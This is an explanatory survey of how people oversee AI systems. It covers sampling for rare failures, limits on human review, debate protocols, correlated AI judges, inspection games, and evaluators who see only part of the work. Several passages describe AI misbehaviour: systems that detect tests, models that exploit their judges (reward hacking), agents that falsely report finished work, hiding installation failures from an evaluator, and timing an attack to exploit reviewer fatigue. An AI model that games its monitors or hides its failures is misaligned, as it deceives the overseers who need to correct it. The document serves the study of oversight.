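The construction doesn't work against an overseer who draws her tests at random from real use once the developer can no longer change the system. If the system behaves wrongly on 1% of uses, 300 random tests have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. The argument therefore shows that she can't be certain the system never fails, but she can still put a statistical limit on how often it does. Under the rule of three, that limit is never zero. Random tests are less reliable if the system can recognise them and behave differently.

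Gumbau Mezquita also points out that checking takes time. If a system modifies itself and keeps working while the verifier checks the new version, it is running a version nobody has approved. The overseer can pause the system until the check is complete, but then she loses the work it would have done.

### Making failures more common

Importance sampling lets a tester study rare failures without waiting for them to occur at their natural rate. The tester samples from a modified model that fails more often, then gives each result a weight equal to

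probability under the original model / probability under the modified model

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the modified one does so once in 10. Each harmful answer from the modified model then has a weight of about 1/1,000. In 500 samples from that model, the tester expects about 50 harmful answers, which gives the correct estimate of (50 × 1/1,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. In 500 samples from the original model, she would usually see none.

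In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) created the modified model by changing the original's internal activations so that it refused less often. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

They also show why testing one answer per prompt can be misleading. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. These figures depend heavily on the automated judge's accuracy. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

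The modified model also has to produce every important kind of failure often enough. Suppose the original model fails in two ways, A and B, each once in 10,000 attempts. The modified model produces A once in 10 attempts but B only once in a million. In 500 samples, the tester almost always sees only A, and her estimate is about half the true rate. About one test in 2,000 includes a B, whose weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 20%, so the estimates are correct on average even though almost all of them are too low.

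*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to limit this problem. It trains the modified model to produce the rare event more often, but keeps it closer to the original when the weights become too uneven. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used for training.

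The estimates were still rough: with 128 samples each, 95% were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, averaged over events rarer than one in 10 million. The largest model had about 2.6 billion parameters, and many of the events were simple, such as the appearance of particular tokens, because the researchers needed to know the true probabilities. The method also estimates risk for only one prompt at a time. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to others.

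A tester without access to a model's internals can estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. Suppose she defines six increasingly severe levels of behaviour, and each occurs in 10% of the cases that reached the previous level. The most severe then has a probability of one in a million, which she can estimate with 6,000 samples, 1,000 per level. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses this approach to study severe resource consumption in 12 language models. The approach requires a score that measures how close behaviour is to the failure. If an agent deletes a database without earlier warning signs, there may be no useful intermediate levels.

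Any of these methods can give an estimate that is too low or too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes scoring them with separate penalties for the two errors, because an underestimate can hide a real danger, while an overestimate wastes auditing effort.

### Choosing test items and extrapolating

Active testing adapts active learning to estimate a model's average performance from fewer labels. A second model, called a surrogate, predicts which items would be most informative. The tester then adjusts for having chosen some kinds of item more often than others. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) notes that such methods usually count only the cost of labelling, which can make repeatedly training the surrogate seem worthwhile.

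That computation made active testing hard to use with large models. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reduces it by using a language model with labelled examples in its prompt as the surrogate, instead of training one. The surrogate can be smaller than the model under test and doesn't need updating as new labels arrive. The tester can also choose items well without first running the model under test on them. The method relies on the surrogate to predict where that model is likely to fail. If the surrogate is confidently wrong about the same rare cases as the model under test, the tester will seldom choose them.

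In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the worst cases in a small test. For each query, they measure the probability that the model produces a particular behaviour. They fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities to predict how the maximum will grow with the number of queries. The method assumes that −ln p is proportional to a power of n, where p is the highest probability expected among n queries.

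Suppose the maximum p is about 0.00005 among 100 queries and 0.0003 among 1,000, so that −ln p falls from about 10 to 8. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies −ln p by 0.8. The curve predicts a maximum of about 0.002 among 10,000 queries and 0.006 among 100,000, even though the tester has examined only 1,000.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In tests of the worst query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler curve fitted to all the queries. Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because that is quick to calculate.

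The method assumes that the ten worst cases already follow the pattern of the extreme tail. It also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which fails if attackers learn from failed attempts or users find new uses for the model. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would go far beyond their evidence.

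### Using knowledge of how the system works

Knowing how a system works can save far more tests than any sampling method. Suppose an AI agent can make payments only through a separate program that rejects anything over $100. An overseer who wants to rule out larger payments can check that program instead of reviewing 3 million payments. Her conclusion depends on the program being correct and on the agent having no other way to pay.

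Wang similarly argues that access to a model's weights doesn't by itself reduce the number of labels needed to measure calibration. Access helps if it shows that the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy must follow a curve with only a few unknown numbers. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) tests methods that extrapolate from a model's activations to outputs too rare to sample. These methods also have to assume a shape for the tail of the distribution, which ordinary samples rarely reach.

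### What current test sets can support

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has tried to make its tests resemble real use. Before releasing a new model, it takes recent conversations, removes the older model's reply from each and has the new model write a replacement. The share of bad replies serves as a forecast of the share in real use, which the company can check after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that this method gave informative estimates for four GPT-5-series models. For GPT-5.4, the researchers recorded their predictions before seeing the outcomes.

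According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the study used about 1.3 million conversations. AlgeriaTech reports that the estimates were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate, but that the method can't reliably detect behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 10 million messages a day, once in 200,000 is 50 times a day. The forecasts also assume that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. Agents are harder to simulate because the simulation must also produce realistic responses from software tools.

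Long tasks limit the number of tests even more. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, rates tasks by how long they take skilled people. Its 2026 suite has 228 tasks, but only 5 take 16 hours or longer. If a model completed all five, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate for such tasks would still be 45%. This figure comes from the exact formula, because the rule of three is inaccurate for so few trials. The task lengths are also uncertain, since only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at 8 hours or more have measured human times and the rest have estimates.

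To rule out a failure rate above 1% on 16-hour tasks, a tester would need to see the system complete about 300 of them without a failure. Timing one person on each task would take 4,800 hours, or about 2.4 years of full-time skilled work.

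## Reviewing AI work with limited human attention

A test can estimate how often a system fails, but someone has to look at today's outputs to find which ones are wrong. A reviewer who needs six minutes per item can check 80 in an eight-hour day. If an AI system produces 800 outputs a day, she can check 10% of them, and if it produces 1,600, only 5%.

Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong and a reviewer checks 80 outputs a day, chosen at random. At 800 outputs a day, she finds 1.6 of the 16 errors on average. At 1,600, she still finds 1.6, but there are now 32 errors, so the number she misses rises from about 14 to about 30. Checking every output would leave her 36 seconds for each one at the lower volume and 18 seconds at the higher.

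### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

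By the end, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company's total was 3.1 times as high, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by moving review to AI tools:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
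| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares cover the same periods as the totals, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment.

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as roughly flat. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because a lenient reviewer merges bad code as readily as good code. Reverts are better evidence, since merging bad code should lead to more of them, but only once someone notices the fault. An undiscovered security hole doesn't cause a revert, and neither does code that will be hard to change in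 two years.

Bug fixes per developer also grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for pull requests overall. The researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. They conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they can't rule out a slower decline.

The reviews that the company dropped may also have had little value, if they seldom changed a decision. The flat rates are consistent with this explanation, but also with a buildup of hidden faults. To distinguish between the two, the company could ask experts to examine a random sample of the unreviewed changes in full, though this would take more of the reviewers' time.

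### The economics of verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this kind of shortage across the whole economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because it depends on human time and experience. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. The two costs divide work into four zones:

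| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

In the runaway risk zone, a company can profit from using work that nobody has checked. Suppose each output has a 1% chance of causing a loss of $1,000, and a check that would prevent the loss costs $5. The expected loss is $10, so the check is worth its price. But if other people bear 90% of the loss, the company expects to lose only $1 and skips the check. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that make companies bear more of these losses.

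They also expect the supply of qualified reviewers to shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so automating it removes that training. Meanwhile, existing experts turn their knowledge into data that trains their replacements.

The model's main assumption is that verification will keep taking human time roughly in proportion to the amount of work. This doesn't hold when a mechanical check is available, because a reliable software test can be written once and run on a million outputs. It also doesn't hold when an overseer only needs to know the failure rate. If a random sample of 300 outputs contains no failures, the overall rate is probably below about 1%, whether the system produced 10,000 outputs or 10 million. The assumption is most plausible when any single output could do serious harm and only an expert can recognise the harmful ones.

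The software company behaved largely as the model predicts. Work that no person reviewed grew much faster than human-reviewed work, and the company recruited more reviewers but not nearly enough to keep up. However, its revert rate stayed flat, which gives no evidence of the hidden losses that Catalini and colleagues expect. The case therefore supports their account of the shortage better than their account of its consequences.

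### Tired reviewers

A reviewer who checks 80 items a day may not read the last one as carefully as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what this could mean for an AI agent that runs commands and edits files. A guard program scores each action for risk. It allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to a human reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous action at her ℓ-th review is

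r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is her capacity. With a capacity of 25, she catches every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews, 60% of them at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if she reviews everything |
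|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, sending the reviewer everything is less safe than sending her about two-thirds. No people took part, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve.

It also depends on the order of the reviews. In this model, a review makes her less reliable only in later reviews, so if she could start with the riskiest actions, adding safer ones at the end of the queue wouldn't affect the earlier reviews. Even at her most tired, she would catch 20% of the remaining dangerous actions, whereas the guard would let them all through. Sending her everything would then be the safest policy. The warning therefore applies mainly to actions that arrive one at a time and can't wait.

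An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding a malicious action behind many routine ones. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 routine actions if the guard sends 88% of routine actions for review. If the guard sends only 26%, the attack never succeeds with fewer than about 100 routine actions.

Turan also measured how far three reviewers agreed about which of the 125 actions were safe, needed approval or should be blocked. The reviewers were language models playing cautious, pragmatic and rule-following characters. Their agreement score, κ, was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. This shows that a model's attitude to risk affects its labels, but it doesn't measure how much human reviewers disagree.

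Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that people who face constant requests for approval start to approve them out of habit. They recommend that agents ask only before actions that are uncertain, hard to reverse or likely to affect other people, and that they ask in time for a person to prevent the action, such as before sending a payment. They audited 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that 37 clearly described how the system records what an agent does, but only 6 clearly described where a person or a policy could stop the agent. Companies may have controls they don't publish, which the audit would miss.

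### Where to spend the labels

People also use their time to correct estimates that an AI system makes. A company might ask a language model to predict how customers would answer a survey, then pay some real customers to answer it. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how many human answers to buy for each question. If the company knows how hard each question is to correct, it should choose

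n ∝ √(w · A / c)

where n is the number of human answers, w is the question's importance and c is the price of an answer. A is the difficulty, the variation in people's answers that remains after the company has made the best use of the model's predictions.

The square root appears because each extra answer helps less than the one before. The error for a question is A/n, so one more answer reduces it by about A/n². The company's allocation is best when another dollar would reduce the weighted error equally on every question.

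In the survey that Ye and colleagues used, the hardest question had a difficulty of 0.239 and the easiest 0.024. If a company bought 400 answers to these two questions, and the questions were equally important and cost the same per answer, the best split would be 304 for the hard one and 96 for the easy one. The total error would be 21% lower than with 200 each.

A model's answers to a question can be easy to correct even if they are always wrong. If the model overstates every customer's satisfaction by exactly one point, a few human answers are enough to find the error and subtract it. If its estimates are too high for some customers and too low for others in no clear pattern, the company needs many more human answers.

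The company doesn't know beforehand how difficult each question is, so Ye and colleagues' method estimates difficulty from the answers as they come in. It favours questions whose difficulty is high or still uncertain. In synthetic tests, it matched the error of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer human answers. On a real survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, the reduction was at most 4.5%. The benefit was larger in constructed cases where the questions also varied in importance and price.

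This rule improves averages, so it is poorly suited to finding individual harmful outputs. To find those, a reviewer should rank items by the expected loss that a minute of review would prevent. An agent with a well-chosen penalty per question decides when to ask in the same way. Suppose one item takes ten minutes to check and has a 2% chance of causing a $10,000 loss, while another takes one minute and has a 0.5% chance of the same loss. Checking the first is worth $20 a minute and checking the second $50, so the reviewer should check the second first even though it is less likely to be harmful.

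### More judgement from each hour

Scalable oversight means methods that let limited human judgement supervise more AI work, or harder work, than unaided review could. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris focuses on AI systems that take many actions. People could eventually understand any one action, but they don't have time to study them all, so the aim is to get better judgements for each hour of human time. He argues that this case is more central to scalable oversight than the one people often discuss, in which no human could understand the system's actions.

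A developer with 10,000 hours of expert time can spend 36 seconds on each of a million actions or an hour on each of 10,000. In an hour, an expert may find a flaw she would miss in 36 seconds. Shlegeris therefore considers it important to know how many labels powerful models will need in training. If larger models learn more from each label, developers may do better to collect fewer labels and have experts spend longer on each.

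He also distinguishes throughput from latency. A team might review enough items each week but take several days to return each one. An agent that needs approval for a risky action would have to wait, and a model in training would receive feedback on answers from an older version of itself.

Shlegeris's argument relies on his view that the first AI systems able to transform society won't be much more capable than people. He accepts that some actions could be so subtle that checking one would use up a project's whole budget. For those actions, it makes no practical difference whether people could understand them with unlimited time.

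Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had earlier looked for ways to reduce the human feedback that training requires. Developers can use one set of labelled images to train many models, but they need new ratings whenever a model starts giving different answers. He suggested training a second model to predict people's ratings, asking people only about the most informative answers, and making better use of existing data. Predicted ratings save human effort, but the first model may learn to exploit the second one's mistakes, which is a form of reward hacking.

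### Debate as a cheaper check

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a way to reduce what a human has to check. Two AI systems argue about a claim, each trying to expose errors in the other's case, and a human judges the result. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with a large pull request:

1. The first system writes the code.
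2. The second claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
3. The first traces the function step by step to defend it.
4. The second disputes one step, which calls a function from a software library.
5. The first cites the library's documentation.
6. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library.

The judge can now settle the dispute by looking up which version the company runs, without reading the rest of the code.

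Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little a judge may need to read. Suppose a calculation has about a million simple steps, each with two inputs and one output. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step. The other, Bob, either accepts the calculation or points to a step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge needs 20 bits to read which step Bob chose and three more to read its output and inputs. In general, for a calculation with s steps, she has to read at most

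log₂(s) + 3

bits. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one bit. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, no debate can get by with fewer than log₂(n). Nayebi's lower bounds, by contrast, count the bits that people and AI systems must exchange to agree.

A bit in this theorem can take a person much longer to check than to read. In the pull-request example, the judge's answer is a single yes or no, but she has to understand the question and know where to find the library's version. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake.

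### When nobody can find the flaw

An honest debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Suppose a dishonest debater divides a false claim into 1,000 smaller ones, at least one of which must be false, and each would take a year of computing to check. If only one is false and the honest debater has to guess, they have a 99.9% chance of challenging a true one. The challenge then fails, and the judge accepts the false claim. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It arose unplanned in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

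Doubly-efficient debate, a method from 2023, avoids the problem by making the debaters write out a complete argument that a human could check. An honest debater can then win with a realistic amount of computation. But for a pull request, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. This loses one of debate's main attractions, that the debaters only have to work out the details of the disputed part.

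In prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, Alice divides her claim into smaller ones and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses an estimate she thinks is too high or too low, and they debate that smaller claim. Bob only has to give estimates that Alice can't show to be wrong, so he no longer has to find the flaw.

Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps and fails if any one of them is wrong. Bob suspects a flaw but can't find it, so he gives each step a 95% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the whole argument has about a 0.6% chance of being right. To defend the argument, Alice has to show that some of Bob's estimates are too low. She can't reliably do this if she has hidden the flaw so well that she can't find it either.

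An honest Alice can have trouble too. If her argument has about 100 steps and each has a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 90% chance of being right. At 98% per step, that falls to about 13%, and a human judge may be unable to tell 98% from 99.9%. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on small changes in the probabilities. A set of overlapping tests is more stable than a long chain of reasoning, because one doubtful test doesn't undermine the rest.

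To protect the judge, the protocol rejects some correct work, namely true claims whose only supporting arguments are unstable. An honest Bob can still defeat false arguments, on average, with about as much computation as Alice uses. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original main theorem caused by a faulty definition of stability.

### What debate achieved in experiments

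In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with 507 people in five experiments. Participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, each in three turns of up to 100 words.

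Participants chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer and participants could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which isn't a significant change. Combining several judges in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

A 600-word debate takes about two and a half minutes to read, so an improvement of 16 percentage points is well worth the judge's time. But the final accuracy of 57.6% was still low, and with about 100 people per experiment, it isn't clearly better than the 50% that coin flips would get. Accuracy also started low, with plenty of room to improve, because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic.

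Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this fall could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such differences. In its experiments, one model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In three of five combinations of models, debate improved this score by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with hearing only from the model that wrote the solution. In the other two, it made no clear difference.

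Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's points, but not when the judge merely repeated them. This pattern is based on only five combinations, so it is still just a promising hypothesis. The first critique provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. One critique also takes less time to read than a full debate, so it may be the better choice if the same holds for human judges.

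A model can also learn to win debates dishonestly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the trained model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. The researchers then trained the model to write solutions and criticise them. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and if six favoured it, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

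Debate raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training with the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The critic could write at most 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long ones. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to exploiting the judge unless developers restrict the players. A word limit helps, but it can prevent a critic from explaining a complicated error.

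### AI judges and shared mistakes

Replacing the human judge with an AI system makes each check much cheaper, but a panel of AI judges provides less evidence than its size suggests. If k judges are equally accurate and any two have errors with a correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. On 341 of 1,000 items, the judges were either all right or all wrong, and on 51 of those they were all wrong. If their errors had been independent, they would have been all wrong on less than one item.

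Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models share more errors, as do models from the same developer. Replacing weak judges with better ones may therefore reduce errors but also make the judges less independent.

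Different kinds of judge can also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with cheaper models that also grade work against a set of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the mistakes that one of the cheaper models made with high confidence. Some of these mistakes may have occurred because the AI judges applied the written criteria too literally, while the human raters followed unwritten conventions.

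The mistakes also tend to favour the system under review. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the errors by the three best small judges were acceptances of a wrong answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) finds that judges miss shortcuts in solutions with correct answers when the problems are beyond the judges' own ability. This is a serious weakness, because overseers most need help with the problems that are hardest to judge.

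Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence. The panel results support this warning if the overseer treats nine votes as nine independent opinions. But a panel of nine that is equivalent to 2.2 independent judges is still better than one judge, and a judge can also improve by gathering new evidence.

In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate phones and computers. Such an agent may report that it has saved a file when it hasn't. A judge that looked once at the record of the task wrongly accepted 15% of failures on Android tasks and 28% on desktop tasks. When the researchers let the judge open files and query databases to see what the agent had changed, those rates fell to 8% and 14%.

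Reading the saved file gave the judge evidence that didn't depend on the agent's account. The judge and the agent used the same underlying model, so the improvement didn't come from a more independent judge. The judge gave no verdict on about a fifth of the tasks, and the researchers counted these as rejections. Someone would have to check or discard those tasks.

An imperfect AI judge can still save a human reviewer a lot of time. Suppose a reviewer can check 80 outputs a day but receives 1,600, of which 32 are wrong. An AI judge flags 80% of the wrong ones and 3% of the others, about 73 in total. If she reviews all the flagged outputs, she finds about 26 errors a day, compared with an average of 1.6 if she checked 80 outputs at random.

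About six errors a day remain among the outputs that the judge didn't flag. A second judge that also missed 20% of errors would leave about one if its misses were independent of the first judge's, but all six if it missed the same errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted labels, which usually have to come from people.

The reviewer has time for about seven more items a day, which she could pick at random from those the judge didn't flag. About one in 240 unflagged items is wrong, so she would need about 34 working days to find one error the judge missed.

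## When the observed system responds to being observed

A random sample of unflagged outputs can show how often an AI judge misses errors, provided the outputs would have been the same without the sampling. The earlier cost calculations also make this assumption when they use a fixed chance of harm to determine whether checking is worthwhile. But if an AI system's behaviour depends on how often people check it, or on whether it can tell that they are checking, the chance of harm depends partly on the overseer's policy.

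The political scientist George Tsebelis gave the name "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" to the mistake of treating a contest as one person's decision problem when the opponent also reacts, as Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) explain in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*. A driver commits the fallacy if she considers only how likely the police are to catch her and ignores that the police respond to how many people speed.

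### The inspection game

*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) traces much of the early work on inspection games to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to monitor arms control agreements. In the simplest inspection game, one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check.

Suppose an AI system gains g from misconduct that nobody catches and loses L if the overseer catches it. If she checks with probability q, and a check always reveals misconduct, the system's expected gain from misconduct is

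(1 − q) · g − q · L

This is zero or less when

q ≥ g / (g + L)

With g = 1 and L = 9, checking 10% of outputs is enough to deter misconduct. If a check catches only a share λ of misconduct, deterrence requires checking at least g / (λ(g + L)) of the outputs, which is 20% when a check catches half. If a check catches less than 10%, even checking every output won't deter misconduct.

The reviewer in the earlier example could check 80 outputs a day. With these payoffs, that is just enough to deter misconduct when the system produces 800. If the system produces 1,600, she can check only 5% of them, and misconduct gains the system 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 on average. To deter it, she would need twice the reviewing time or a penalty of 19.

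Deterrence also changes what a check is worth. In the earlier deployment example, a harmless output earned the overseer 1, a harmful one lost her 20, and a check cost 0.3. Suppose the system has an opportunity for misconduct in 3% of its outputs. If it takes every opportunity whatever the overseer does, her best policy is to check everything, which earns 0.97 − 0.3 = 0.67 per output. If the risk of getting caught deters the system, she can check a random 10% of outputs, and every output is harmless. The checks then cost an average of 0.03 per output, so she earns 0.97.

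These checks find nothing, because the system has stopped misbehaving. An overseer who valued each check by what it was likely to find would stop checking, and the misconduct would return. If she decides separately each time whether to check, she is indifferent when the chance of harm is 0.3/20, or 1.5%. In the only equilibrium, the system takes half of its opportunities to misbehave and she checks 10% of the time. She then earns 0.685 per output, barely more than with a system that ignores her checks.

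A larger penalty doesn't reduce misconduct in that equilibrium. Raising L from 9 to 99 lowers the rate of checking to 1%, but misconduct stays at 1.5% because its rate depends only on the overseer's costs and benefits. Ishikawa and Fontanari call this the central paradox of law enforcement. The paradox doesn't arise in Kolokoltsov and colleagues' version, where the inspector collects the fine, so a larger fine makes checking more worthwhile.

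The overseer can avoid the problem by committing to a rate of checking in advance. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership, where the inspector announces a strategy and is bound by it. For example, a rule could commit a company to reviewing 10% of an agent's actions, however few faults the reviews find.

Ishikawa and Fontanari also simulated populations in which individuals copy others who do better. High penalties then did suppress crime, because chance fluctuations tended to eliminate it. But when inspectors were extremely scarce, the penalty made no difference. If crime started out too rare for inspection to be worthwhile, everyone eventually became a criminal, probably because the few inspectors gave up before crime had time to grow. AI reviewers are also scarce compared with the outputs they oversee, but a model of people imitating their neighbours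 is weak evidence about how an AI system would behave.

### What deterrence assumes about an AI system

The calculation assumes that the system responds to penalties. Training is one way to produce this response, because it makes behaviour with low rewards less common. A deployed model whose parameters stay fixed doesn't learn from a penalty, so the prospect of one can deter it only if the model considers consequences such as restrictions or retraining, and even then it can't deter honest mistakes.

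The overseer must also be able to recognise misconduct. If she reads a harmful code change and approves it, the system keeps the gain and avoids the loss. For misconduct she can't recognise, λ is zero and no rate of checking satisfies the condition.

Finally, the system must be unable to predict the checks. If the reviewer always checks the first 80 of the day's 800 outputs, the average rate is still 10%, but the other 720 are never checked. Some of the earliest inspection models allowed for an opponent who could count the inspector's visits. If the number of inspections is fixed, such an opponent can wait until the inspector has used them all.

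### Learning from someone who sees only part of the work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on preference labels from human evaluators. Earlier theory assumed the evaluator could see everything relevant. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied an evaluator who sees only part of what happened, such as a log of the results. If what she sees follows a fixed rule and she makes enough comparisons, training favours whatever looks best to her, which may differ from what is best.

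In their main example, an assistant has to install a graphics driver and then a second program that depends on it. Installing the driver is worth 1, and installing the second program adds 10. If the second installation fails, that lowers the total by 5. The assistant can also install the second program in a way that hides any error message. Hiding a failure lowers the total by a further r, because the evaluator dislikes having failures hidden from her.

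When the log shows only that the driver installed correctly, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. If she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is p, her estimate of the result is

(1 − p) · 1 + p · (−4 − r) = 1 − p(5 + r)

A visible failure is worth −4. Hiding it therefore raises her estimate whenever p is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, the assistant benefits from hiding failures unless she is at least 83% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure. If she thinks the chance is 50%, the outcomes are:

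| Outcome | True value | Evaluator's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both programs installed | 11 | 11 |
| Assistant stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Visible failure | −4 | −4 |
| Hidden failure | −5 | −2 |

If the second installation works half the time, an assistant that shows its failures achieves 3.5 on average, and the evaluator estimates its performance correctly. An assistant that hides them achieves only 3.0 but appears to achieve 4.5, so training favours hiding. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Training that follows the evaluator's estimates is enough to produce it, even if the assistant has no intention to deceive.

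More suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose the second installation works only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the driver and earn 1. If the evaluator is 90% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure, she values stopping at −4.4. Trying the installation openly earns −2.5 on average, and she values it correctly, so training favours a pointless attempt whose main benefit is to show that the assistant has nothing to hide. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work she did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

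When the evaluator's view follows a fixed rule, this kind of training can provably go wrong in only two ways. If it favours a worse policy over the truly best one, the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

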